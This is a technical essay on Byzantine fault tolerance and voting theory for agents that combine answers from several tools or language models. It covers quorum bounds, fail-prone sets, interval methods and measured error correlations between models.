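Some claims are easy to verify. If an agent asks for the factors of a large number, it can check each answer by multiplying. It can then discard false answers, so one true answer is enough. If at most f sources are faulty, any f + 1 sources include at least one honest one, so f + 1 sources are enough as long as the honest ones reply. Schneider arrives at the same number for computers that stop when they fail and never produce a wrong output.

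The opening year of a bridge is harder to verify. A digital signature from the bridge authority would prove that a tool had passed on the authority's record unaltered, but the record itself could be wrong.

Signatures can't stop a faulty source from withholding a newer record. Malkhi and Reiter, in *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, consider servers that store signed certificates for encryption keys. A faulty server can't forge a certificate, but it can ignore the notice that cancels a stolen key and keep handing out the old certificate. They state, without giving the proof, that a service of this kind needs at least 3f + 1 servers to tolerate f faulty ones.

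### Updates that reach only some sources

When data change and are unsigned, an agent must deal with false claims from faulty sources and outdated claims from honest ones. Suppose five databases record how many lanes a bridge has, and one of them may be faulty. When the bridge is widened from four lanes to six, the bridge authority sends the databases the new number with a date. It waits for only four of them to confirm the change, because the fifth might never respond. An agent that later reads four databases may read the one that missed the update.

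Malkhi and Reiter solve this with masking quorums. A *quorum* is a set of sources large enough that its replies suffice for a decision. If the authority writes to q of the n databases and the agent reads q of them, the two quorums share at least 2q − n databases. Up to f of the shared databases may be faulty, and the agent needs f + 1 honest ones with the new value, so 2q − n must be at least 2f + 1. A quorum also can't be larger than n − f, since f databases may not respond. Substituting q = n − f gives n − 2f ≥ 2f + 1, or

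n ≥ 4f + 1.

With five databases and quorums of four, any two quorums share at least three databases, of which at least two are non-faulty. The agent discards every value reported by fewer than two databases and takes the most recent of the rest. If the faulty database reports eight lanes with a later date, the agent discards that value because no other database reports it. If the faulty database instead reports four lanes, as the outdated database does, two databases report that value, but its date is older. The agent arrives at six lanes in both cases. With only four databases, the overlap could contain a single non-faulty database, and the agent couldn't distinguish its new value from a false one.

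An agent that doesn't know f can't work out how many sources must report a value before it can accept it. The only alternative Malkhi and Reiter know of is to pick the most common value, which requires more sources because false replies can match the outdated ones. Of the n − f replies, f may be false and another f outdated. The remaining n − 3f must be at least as many as those 2f, so n ≥ 5f. The agent breaks a tie by taking the newer value.

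Both bounds require a writer that makes sure each update reaches a full quorum. Nobody does this for unrelated websites, so an agent that queries five of them about the lanes doesn't get the guarantee.

### Agents that must agree with each other

Lamport and colleagues' bound applies to participants, such as their generals, who must agree with each other. Reaching agreement is harder than reading, because a faulty participant can tell the others different things.

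Suppose agents A, B and C must enter the same year in a shared guidebook, and one of them may be faulty. A looks up the year and reports it to the other two, who must use A's year if A is honest. B hears 1932 from A, but C tells B that A said 1931. Either C is misreporting what A said or A gave them different years, and B can't tell which. Since A may be honest, B has to enter 1932. By the same reasoning, C has to enter 1931 if it hears 1931 from A. So if A is faulty and tells B 1932 and C 1931, B and C enter different years.

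A fourth agent solves the problem. B, C and D tell each other what they heard from A, and each takes the majority of the three reports. If A is honest, at most one of the others lies, so at least two of the three reports are correct. If A is faulty, the others are all honest and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same result.

Lamport and colleagues prove that tolerating f faulty participants requires at least 3f + 1 participants in total. If 3f participants could reach agreement, three could too, with each simulating f of them, but three participants can't reach agreement when one is faulty. Approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, requires just as many participants. Signatures remove the limit because C can no longer forge a statement by A.

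The bound applies when the agents may be faulty. If one operator runs three honest agents and only the tools may be faulty, the agents can share their notes.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee a true answer. Loyal generals watching the same enemy may disagree about whether to attack. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that in that case neither decision is bad. In the bridge example, though, one of the two years is wrong even if the honest sources are evenly divided.

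### Which bound to use

| Situation | Sources needed | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can verify each claim | f + 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| One agent hears from every honest source | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| One agent must decide while f honest replies may be missing | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Several agents, some faulty, must agree | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Updates reach only some sources, and the agent knows f | 4f + 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
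| Updates reach only some sources, and the agent counts votes without knowing f | 5f | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Not every task involving Byzantine faults requires 3f + 1 replicas, although that number is often mistakenly quoted as a general requirement. Castro and Liskov's system uses 3f + 1 replicas because they have to agree on the order in which they process requests, but a client accepts a result as soon as f + 1 of them have returned it.

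An agent that asks tools about a fixed fact is in the same position as that client, and its tools do not need to reach agreement among themselves. To tolerate f Byzantine tools, it needs 2f + 1 tools, plus one for each honest tool that may fail to reply. With five tools, it can therefore tolerate two Byzantine tools if all the honest tools reply, but only one if an honest tool may time out.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) uses 2f + 1 agents but justifies that number incorrectly. The system, from the company Lyzr, divides a job into small steps, has several language models carry out each step, and takes the majority answer. Patel and colleagues argue that 2f + 1 agents are enough because a model's errors are not malicious and so count as crashes. But a crashed component gives no answer, whereas a mistaken model gives a false one. If the errors were crashes, a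 single program reading all the answers would need only f + 1 agents. 2f + 1 is the right number because one program reads all the answers, and it would still be right if the faulty agents were malicious.

A bound also doesn't show how often more than f agents will fail. Patel and colleagues calculate this by assuming that agents make errors independently, in which case five agents that are each wrong 5% of the time produce a wrong majority about 0.12% of the time. They report 3.4 errors per million steps with up to 13 agents, which is the "Six Sigma" standard in manufacturing.

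They also estimate a correlation ρ of 0.08 between the errors of different model families. Their formula for correlated errors limits the error rate to (1 − ρ)P + ρp, where p is one agent's error rate and P is the error rate of a majority vote if agents err independently. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the limit is about 0.4%, more than a thousand times their target. The true rate may be lower, but the formula no longer guarantees the target. Patel and colleagues put the highest tolerable correlation at about 0.99 for 11 agents, but solving their formula gives about 0.00005, even for 13.

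### Fail-prone sets

Assuming that at most f sources are faulty means treating all groups of f sources as equally able to fail together and ruling out any larger failure. Malkhi and Reiter point out that servers in the same place, under the same administrator or with the same software may fail together. They therefore list groups of sources, called *fail-prone sets*, and assume that one of these groups contains all the faulty sources. The assumption of at most f faults is the special case in which the fail-prone sets are all the groups of f sources.

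The agent then accepts a value if no single fail-prone set contains all the tools that returned it, since at least one of those tools must be non-faulty. The table applies this rule to the bridge, for which T1, T2 and T3 return 1932 and T4 and T5 return 1931.

| What may fail | Fail-prone sets | Do the backers of 1932 fit in one set? | Do the backers of 1931 fit in one set? | Accepted year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
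| Any two tools | All ten pairs | No | Yes | 1932 |
| T1 to T3 together, or T4, or T5 | {T1, T2, T3}, {T4}, {T5} | Yes | No | 1931 |
| T1 to T3 together, or T4 and T5 together | {T1, T2, T3}, {T4, T5} | Yes | Yes | None |
| Any two tools, or T1 to T3 together | All ten pairs and {T1, T2, T3} | Yes | Yes | None |

The first two rows show opposite conclusions from the same five claims, and each conclusion follows from its row's assumption. The agent therefore has to use evidence from outside the vote to decide which assumption is true. It might learn that T1, T2 and T3 buy their data from the same company, or infer from their shared errors on other bridges that they copy each other.

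An agent that allows for both dangers is in the fourth row and can't accept either year. A sixth tool, T6, from outside the group would help. If the list then contained every pair among the six tools as well as {T1, T2, T3}, the agent could accept whichever of the two years T6 gave.

One reader of a fixed fact can always reach an answer if no two fail-prone sets together contain all the sources. With at most f faults, two sets contain at most 2f sources, so 2f + 1 sources are enough. Malkhi and Reiter prove that masking quorums require that no four fail-prone sets together contain all the sources. For signed data that change, they state that no three sets may together contain all the sources. The three groups in the second row of the table are therefore enough for the opening year but not for the number of lanes. If at most one group is faulty, masking quorums need at least five groups.

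Creating separate groups can take work. Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently. They say that for this to hold against an attacker, each replica should have its own version of the program and operating system, its own administrator and its own password. For lookup tools, the origin of the data matters at least as much, because three well-protected servers that load the same file will all return the same errors.

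### Numerical claims

Tools that measure a quantity rarely return exactly the same number, so counting identical claims doesn't work well. Keith Marzullo's method, developed for sensors, has each source give an interval instead. A correct source's interval contains the true value, so if at most f of the n sources are faulty, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. The agent finds the lowest and highest points that lie in at least n − f intervals and returns the range between them.

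Suppose five tools give the length of a bridge in metres.

| Tool | Interval |
|---|---|
| T1 | 500–510 |
| T2 | 504–512 |
| T3 | 506–516 |
| T4 | 498–507 |
| T5 | 530–540 |

If at most one tool is faulty, the true length must lie in at least four intervals, which limits it to 506–507 metres. If two may be faulty, it only has to lie in three, and the range widens to 504–510 metres.

A plausible wrong interval widens the result more here than an implausible one. If T5 gave 504–510 instead of 530–540, the result for one fault would widen from 506–507 to 504–510. T5 still couldn't push the true length out of the range, because the four correct intervals all contain it. If no length lay in enough intervals, that would show that the agent had underestimated the number of faulty tools.

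The method fails if honest tools overstate their precision. A tool that gives 505.0–505.1 metres for a bridge 507 metres long counts as faulty, although its error is small.

When sources give single numbers, the agent can take the median, one of the two ways of combining reports that Lamport and colleagues suggest. If at most f of 2f + 1 sources are faulty, the median always falls within the range of the non-faulty values. For example, if three non-faulty tools give 505, 507 and 508 metres and two faulty ones both give 900, the median is 508, while the mean is 664.

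### When honest sources are wrong

Under the bounds, any source that is wrong about the bridge is faulty, even the careful newspaper with a single misprint, so f must include sources that are mistaken as well as those that lie.

Schneider notes that designers usually choose f from statistics on how often components fail. Suppose that none of the five tools is malicious and that their errors are independent. More than two are wrong on about 0.9% of questions if each tool has an accuracy of 0.9, and on about 32% if each has an accuracy of 0.6. Assuming at most two faults is therefore reasonable at the higher accuracy but unsafe at the lower one. An agent that expects malicious tools as well as ordinary errors needs even more tools.

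Truth discovery allows for honest mistakes from the start, so it can disagree with Byzantine fault tolerance about the same replies. With accuracies of 0.6 for T1 to T3 and 0.9 for T4 and T5, the Bayesian vote gave 1931 a probability of 0.705. But if at most two tools are faulty, the same replies prove that the answer is 1932.

If the bridge opened in 1931, three tools are wrong, which the Bayesian vote treats as possible. With ten possible false years, the five tools would make exactly these claims about 5 times in 100,000 if 1931 were true and about 2 times in 100,000 if 1932 were true. Assuming at most two faults therefore excludes 1931, the more probable year, before the claims are counted.

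Both methods can fail when their assumptions are wrong. The Bayesian vote relies on the good records of T4 and T5, so an attacker who controls both can make the agent believe a false year. The threshold ignores those records and lets three careless tools outvote two careful ones. The threshold is the better choice if someone has a reason to lie and could control at most two tools. If honest mistakes are the main danger, the Bayesian vote uses more of what the agent knows.

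Both theories favour 1931 if T1, T2 and T3 depend on each other. Discounting copied votes raised the probability of 1931 to 0.995, and treating {T1, T2, T3} as a fail-prone set also leads to 1931. The disagreement above is therefore partly about whether the votes for 1932 count as three pieces of evidence or one.

### Groups of language models

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that a group of seven language-model agents can reach the right answer when six are malicious. They contrast this with the classical limit, which requires that fewer than one third be malicious. In their method, CP-WBFT, each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour with higher confidence than its own. The group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence.

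The researchers measured confidence by asking the agents for a number between 0 and 1 and, separately, by applying a simple classifier to the model's internal state. The table gives the share of agents with the right answer before and after the procedure, when every agent could communicate with every other.

| Confidence measure | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | Mathematics | 70.0% | 90.0% |
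| Stated by the agent | Safety questions | 25.7% | 30.0% |
| Read from internal state | Mathematics | 14.3% | 100% |
| Read from internal state | Safety questions | 14.3% | 100% |

The "malicious" agents were weaker models that answered the questions normally and did not lie. In the first row, 70% of the initial answers were right, so the six "malicious" agents must have been right at least 65% of the time. Each task also had only ten questions, which the researchers chose because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly.

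The classifier's results are more impressive, since only one agent in seven was right at the start. But the researchers trained it on answers labelled right or wrong, and it works only on models whose internal state the operator can access. Its accuracy on test answers ranged from 84% to 95%, so a perfect score on ten questions may not hold over a larger set.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the version with stated confidence against an agent that actually misbehaved. Their groups had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary, which repeated poor answers from a weak model and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. They compared CP-WBFT with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus. In that method, each agent scores the other agents' answers itself, discards up to three that it rates below its own, and revises its answer using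 the rest, for six rounds.

The table shows the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after they communicated, again with every agent connected to every other.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Agents score the answers themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| 100 mathematics problems | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
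| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |

Vote counting can easily tolerate one liar among seven. Weighting the votes by stated confidence made the group more vulnerable, because the liar could give itself the highest weight. An agent that weights its tools' claims by their stated confidence has the same weakness.

Having the agents score answers themselves removed this weakness, but it was not always better than a plain vote. In a test on HMMT-25 competition problems, four agents using GPT-5.6-sol were grouped with three adversaries, and all four started with the right answer to every question. After the discussion, the majority was right on 93.3% of the questions with the new method and on 10% with CP-WBFT. A vote before the discussion would have been right every time, by four to three.

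Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them. They also tested only one kind of adversary, in groups of seven or nine.

### Judging the content of answers

The proof that counting needs 2f + 1 sources assumes that the agent can't tell which half of an even split is lying. That assumption fails if the agent can recognise a false answer from its content. With a perfect judge, every claim is verifiable and f + 1 sources suffice. Zheng and colleagues' result doesn't break any theorem, because seven agents with six faulty is exactly f + 1. Their classifier acted as the judge, so the result depends on its accuracy.

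If the judges may also be faulty, the agent needs enough of them. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents write answers and separate evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores, and picks the answer with the highest result.

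On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a majority vote. Jo didn't run either vote, but assumed that a two-thirds vote would accept the answer a third of the way down the ranking and a majority vote the one in the middle. The comparison therefore shows that top-ranked answers were better than lower-ranked ones, but it doesn't measure how an ordinary vote would have performed.

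Jo also tested faulty judges on one question with eight honest evaluators, adding colluders who gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. The system chose a good answer with up to six colluders but the bad one with seven, although honest evaluators were still the majority. This failure seems to come from how the system combines scores. Given the honest evaluators' total scores in the example, an ordinary median would still have ranked two correct answers first, with 66 points each against 39 for the colluders' choice.

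Honest judges made mistakes too. In the same example, before Jo added the extra colluders, one wrong answer scored 83.0 and ranked above two correct ones with scores of 80.4 and 55.6. The bad answers the colluders promoted were easy to recognise because Jo had inserted advertisements into them and changed numbers at random.

Judging the content of replies helps more with some questions than others. A model can check the steps of a calculation and may notice an advertisement in the middle of an answer, but the replies "1931" and "1932" contain nothing it can check in this way. Unless a tool also supplies evidence, such as a newspaper report of the opening, the agent has to rely on counting how many tools gave each year.

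## How many independent channels an agent needs

Quorum bounds suit sources that are nearly always right. When honest tools are each wrong one time in five, an agent can instead calculate how often a vote among them will be right. This calculation is simplest when the sources are honest and independent. The agent needs more sources if their accuracy is unknown, if some of them lie, or if they share errors.

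### Honest, independent sources

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether the bridge opened in 1931 or 1932, and an odd number n of independent sources with accuracy A. The probability that most of them are right is the sum of

C(n, k) · A^k · (1 − A)^(n−k)

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sources from n. With three sources and an accuracy of 0.8, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384, so the majority is right with probability 0.896. Five sources raise this to 0.942 and seven to 0.967.

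This probability rises towards 1 as n grows, provided that the sources are independent and A is above one half (Condorcet's jury theorem, 1785). If A is below one half, adding sources makes the vote less accurate. For example, when A is 0.4, a majority vote of three sources is right 35% of the time, and a vote of five is right 32% of the time.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give a simple upper limit on the majority's error rate, exp(−2n(A − ½)²), for n sources with accuracy A. The limit is too loose for choosing an exact number of sources. At an accuracy of 0.8, 26 sources are needed to bring it below 1%, while the exact sum shows that 13 are enough. The limit is more useful for showing the effect of accuracy. The number of sources needed grows with 1/(A − ½)², so an agent needs nine times as many sources at an accuracy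 of 0.6 as at 0.8.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers, as there are for an opening year. If there are ten equally likely false years, two matching reports from independent sources make a year 99.4% probable, compared with 94.1% when there is only one false value. A popular misconception or a liar removes this advantage by concentrating the errors on one year, so it is safer to assume only one false value when planning.

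### Asking one source at a time

An agent can keep collecting independent reports until one answer has a large enough lead, instead of fixing n in advance. If 1931 and 1932 start out equally likely, each report multiplies the odds of the year it supports by A/(1 − A), which is 4 at an accuracy of 0.8. A report for one year cancels a report for the other, so only the lead matters. Four reports to none and six to two both give the leading year odds of 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

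| Lead at which the agent stops | Probability of being right | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 6.6 |

A majority vote of fixed size needs 15 sources to reach 99.6%. The saving comes from stopping early on easy questions, but the agent needs more sources to ask on hard ones. An agent with only five tools can reach a lead of four only if its first four tools agree, which happens on about 41% of questions.

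### Sources of unknown accuracy

These figures assume that the agent knows how accurate its sources are. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied online workers who answer batches of yes-or-no questions and whose accuracy nobody knows beforehand. They describe the quality of a crowd by a single number q, the average of (2A − 1)² over all workers. A worker who tosses a coin contributes 0 to this average and a perfect worker contributes 1. To bring the error rate down to ε, each question needs a number of answers proportional to

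(1/q) · ln(1/ε).

The 1/q is easiest to see in a crowd where a share q of the workers are always right and the rest toss coins. Even someone who knows which workers are reliable has to guess when every worker assigned to a question is tossing a coin. With ℓ answers per question, their error rate is therefore ½(1 − q)^ℓ. If q is 0.36, getting below 1% takes nine answers per question.

Karger and colleagues' method has to estimate the workers' reliability from their answers, as truth discovery does. They prove that it needs only a constant factor more answers than the best possible method. A plain majority vote needs a number of answers proportional to 1/q², or about 40 in this example. But the constant is large. For q = 0.36 and an error rate of 1%, the proof guarantees success only with 471 answers per question. The result is therefore useful for estimating how fast the budget grows as sources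 get worse, but poorly suited to choosing an exact number of answers.

Estimating weights also requires enough shared questions. If each question gets ℓ answers and each source answers r questions, the weighted method beats a majority vote only when (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² is greater than 1. With five sources, each must answer at least three questions if q = 0.36 and at least 27 if q = 0.1. In a test with 28 workers and 50 colour comparisons, where q was about 0.175, the predicted threshold was about five workers per question, and the weighted method began to beat the majority vote at about eight.

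Karger and colleagues also prove that choosing each assignment based on earlier answers can't improve on this rate of growth in the worst case. The sequential rule above saves only a constant factor, which is consistent with this result. The proof assumes that workers are anonymous and never return, but an agent can call the same tools repeatedly, learn which ones are good, and keep using them.

### Adding liars

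Suppose that f of the n sources always back the same false value. The other n − f are honest, with accuracy A, and the true value still needs more than half of all n votes. For odd n, the probability that it wins is the sum of

C(n − f, k) · A^k · (1 − A)^(n−f−k)

over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n − f. The table uses an accuracy of 0.8.

| Sources (n) | No liars | One liar | Two liars |
|---|---|---|---|
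| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 51.2% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 90.1% | 73.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 94.4% | 85.2% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| 13 | 99.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

Nine sources, one of them a liar, do about as well as five honest sources. At this accuracy, each liar requires roughly four extra sources, one to replace the lost vote and the rest to outweigh the false one. At an accuracy of 0.6, about ten are needed because each honest source adds little.

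Three sources meet the quorum bound of 2f + 1 for one liar, but because the honest sources also make mistakes, the majority is right only 64% of the time, less often than a single honest source.

The table is pessimistic in assuming that every honest mistake matches the liar's value, since honest mistakes about a year often differ from one another. But it still depends on a correct limit on the number of liars.

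### Correlated errors and the effective number

Shared errors reduce the value of every additional source. Let eᵢ be 1 if source i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Its variance is A(1 − A), and if every pair of sources has the same error correlation ρ, the covariance of any two is ρA(1 − A). The share of sources that are wrong then has variance

A(1 − A)/n · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For independent sources the bracket is 1. The *effective number of sources* is the number of independent sources that would give the same variance:

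n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, the effective number of independent sources approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.2, five sources are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 3.6, and the limit is five.

The effective number measures how much the share of wrong sources varies from question to question. It does not predict how often the majority is right, a point Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) also make in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Here are two ways three sources could err on 100 bridges.

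| Sources that are wrong | Bridges, pattern A | Bridges, pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 64 |
| One | 36 | 12 |
| Two | 0 | 24 |
| All three | 8 | 0 |
| **Majority right** | **92** | **76** |

In both patterns, each source has an accuracy of 0.8, each pair of sources has a ρ of 0.25, and the effective number of sources is 2. Yet the majority vote is more accurate than a majority vote of three independent sources in pattern A, and less accurate than a single source in pattern B.

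In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that any method that picks one of the sources' answers, whether by voting or by choosing a source for each question, has an accuracy of at most 1 − β, where β is the share of questions on which every source is wrong. Chen also shows that pairwise correlations can't determine β. In pattern A, β is 8%. In pattern B it is zero, so a perfect selector could get every bridge right even though the majority vote gets 24 wrong.

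Predicting the accuracy of a vote therefore requires an assumption about how errors cluster. In *Unanimously Bullish*, a study of three language models that recommend shares, Zhang (2026) assumes that questions differ in difficulty. In this model, each question has its own probability of being answered correctly, these probabilities follow a beta distribution, and the sources answer any given question independently. Zhang applies the model to three voters, but it works for any number. The table compares independent sources with sources with a ρ of 1/6, again at an average accuracy of 0.8.

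| Sources | Majority right, independent | Majority right, ρ = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 88.1% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 90.2% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 91.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 93.75% |

A majority vote of five independent sources is more accurate than a vote of any number of these correlated ones. On the remaining 6.25% of questions, each correlated source is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding sources makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

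Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a similar floor from a different assumption. In their model, a source errs when a hidden normally distributed score falls below a threshold, and the scores of any two sources have correlation r. With unlimited sources, the error rate falls only to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − A) / √r),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The hidden correlation r is larger than ρ. At an accuracy of 0.8, a ρ of 1/6 corresponds to an r of about 0.305, and the floor is 6.4%, almost the same as before.

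Real floors may be higher. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. A normal model of this kind, fitted to the pairwise correlations, predicted 2.1%. The observed figure is based on only 17 problems, but the ratio of observed to predicted, about 2.5, has a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. All the models seem to fail together on some problems in a way that pairwise comparisons don't reveal.

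An agent can still reach a strict target on some questions by abstaining on the rest. With a ρ of 1/6, a value reported by all four sources is 97.2% probable under the beta assumption, compared with 99.6% if the sources are independent. Unanimity is still good evidence, but the chance of error is seven times as high as with independent sources.

### Measured correlations among language models

Hossain and colleagues tested language models as judges that pick the better of two answers. They made ten judges by giving each of five small open models two styles of instruction. The judges' mean error correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent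 judges.

Other studies have found similar losses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 models from eight families on questions about images. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Zhang's stock recommendations came from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

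| Study | Models | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Bugaud | 17 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 2.5 to 3.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Zhang | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

Bugaud calculated the effective number in a different way, from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, so that row is only roughly comparable.

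The highest correlations partly reflect the tasks. In calm markets, the three models in Zhang's study all said "buy" on 97% of the occasions when all three judged the same share, so they were nearly always right or wrong together. When a forecast concerns a surprising event, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, so surprise probably doesn't explain all of the 0.77 correlation, but the human figures come from other questions. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, even on sentences that divided them, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. In Kohli's test, shared difficulty accounted for 7% to 13.5% of the gap between the panel and independent voters on the main data set.

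The nine judges' majority was right on 72.0% of items, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Five judges had an effective number of 1.96, and adding four more raised it by only 0.22. Weighting votes by accuracy and using Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when Kohli fitted them using the right answers.

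In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% some model had the correct answer but the majority answer was wrong. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Random errors would match only about a third of the time, since each question had three wrong options.

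### What makes channels differ

In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs that different people had written separately from one specification would fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million test inputs. Each version was very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if the failures were independent. Some inputs were harder to handle, and programmers working separately made mistakes that affected the same ones.

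For a question of fact, the most important difference between tools is where their data comes from, since tools that read the same supplier's file share its errors. Two tools that use different methods are more likely to disagree. A program that calculates the year a bridge was built by subtracting its age from the current year and a scan of a 1931 newspaper can both be wrong, but for unrelated reasons.

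Repeated calls to the same model add the least variety. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected up to 30 answers from each of 13 open models. On a set of school mathematics problems, at least one of the 30 answers was right 54.4% of the time, but a vote among five scored 34.1%, about the same as a single answer. More samples only make the model's most common answer clearer. The models had to answer before explaining, which kept the scores low, but the same limit applies whenever a model's most common answer is wrong.

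Changing the wording of the instructions or the training run also does little to make judges independent. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, judges with the same style of instruction were no more correlated than judges with different styles. Two versions of one model that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39.

Using different providers or model families helps less than you might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured this for 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They used two kinds of classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal state. The table compares their results with those of three other studies.

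| Study | Correlation within a family or provider | Correlation across |
|---|---|---|
| Bugaud, questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, hard academic questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first classifier | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second classifier | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

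Even the larger reductions may not prevent many shared mistakes. If two sources accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.2, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the probability that both channels err from 9.8% to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 0.15 reduces it to 6.8%. Similarly, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered shared false acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% with one classifier but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. An agent that accepts a weaker second model for variety can therefore have more shared errors.

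How similarly two models answer seems to depend more on their capability than on which company made them. When Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same option, the strongest models clustered together regardless of vendor, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is partly because two models that are nearly always right must nearly always agree. But Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in models' errors. The error correlation between frontier and small open models was only 0.07, and adding five open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8.

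The small models made different errors but also many more of them, so the mixed group's extra independence didn't produce the most accurate vote. Its majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies, whose effective number was 1.4.

Giving each family one vote has a similar drawback. In Bugaud's pool, five of the 17 models belonged to one family, and on 2.5% of the questions in one test the best model was right but the weighted vote of all 17 was wrong. Voting within families first and then between them recovered 26% of those questions, but it lost 1.5 points on the much larger set of easy questions, which cancelled the gain. Giving stronger families more weight improved the total by 0.49 points on the same test but lowered it by 0.60 on questions that required reading text in images, where the largest family was also one of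 the best. Reducing the weight of large families without making all families equal gained 0.17 to 0.31 points on all three tests.

The agent's own language model is also a source. If the agent judges a tool's claims by its own memory, the tool's errors do the most harm when they match answers the model already favors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proves this for a model that is more likely to adopt a wrong answer the more plausible it already rates that answer. If two tools have the same error rate, the one whose mistakes are more like the agent's own is therefore less useful as a check on the agent.

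### When one better source is enough

A single source with an accuracy of 95% is right more often than a majority of five independent sources with an accuracy of 80% each. If the agent adds two of the weaker sources to the better one and takes a plain majority, its accuracy drops from 95% to 94.4%.

Weighting the votes prevents that loss. In the Bayesian vote with one possible false value, the better source has a weight of 2.94 and each weaker one 1.39. Two weaker sources together weigh 2.77, so the vote always follows the better source. A third would bring their total to 4.16, enough to overrule the better source when all three disagree with it.

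Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors are independent, an agent that can use only k sources should choose the k most accurate. This is not always true when errors are correlated, because a less accurate source may add more information than a more accurate one that makes the same errors as the sources already chosen. The agent then has to measure both how accurate the sources are and how much their errors overlap.

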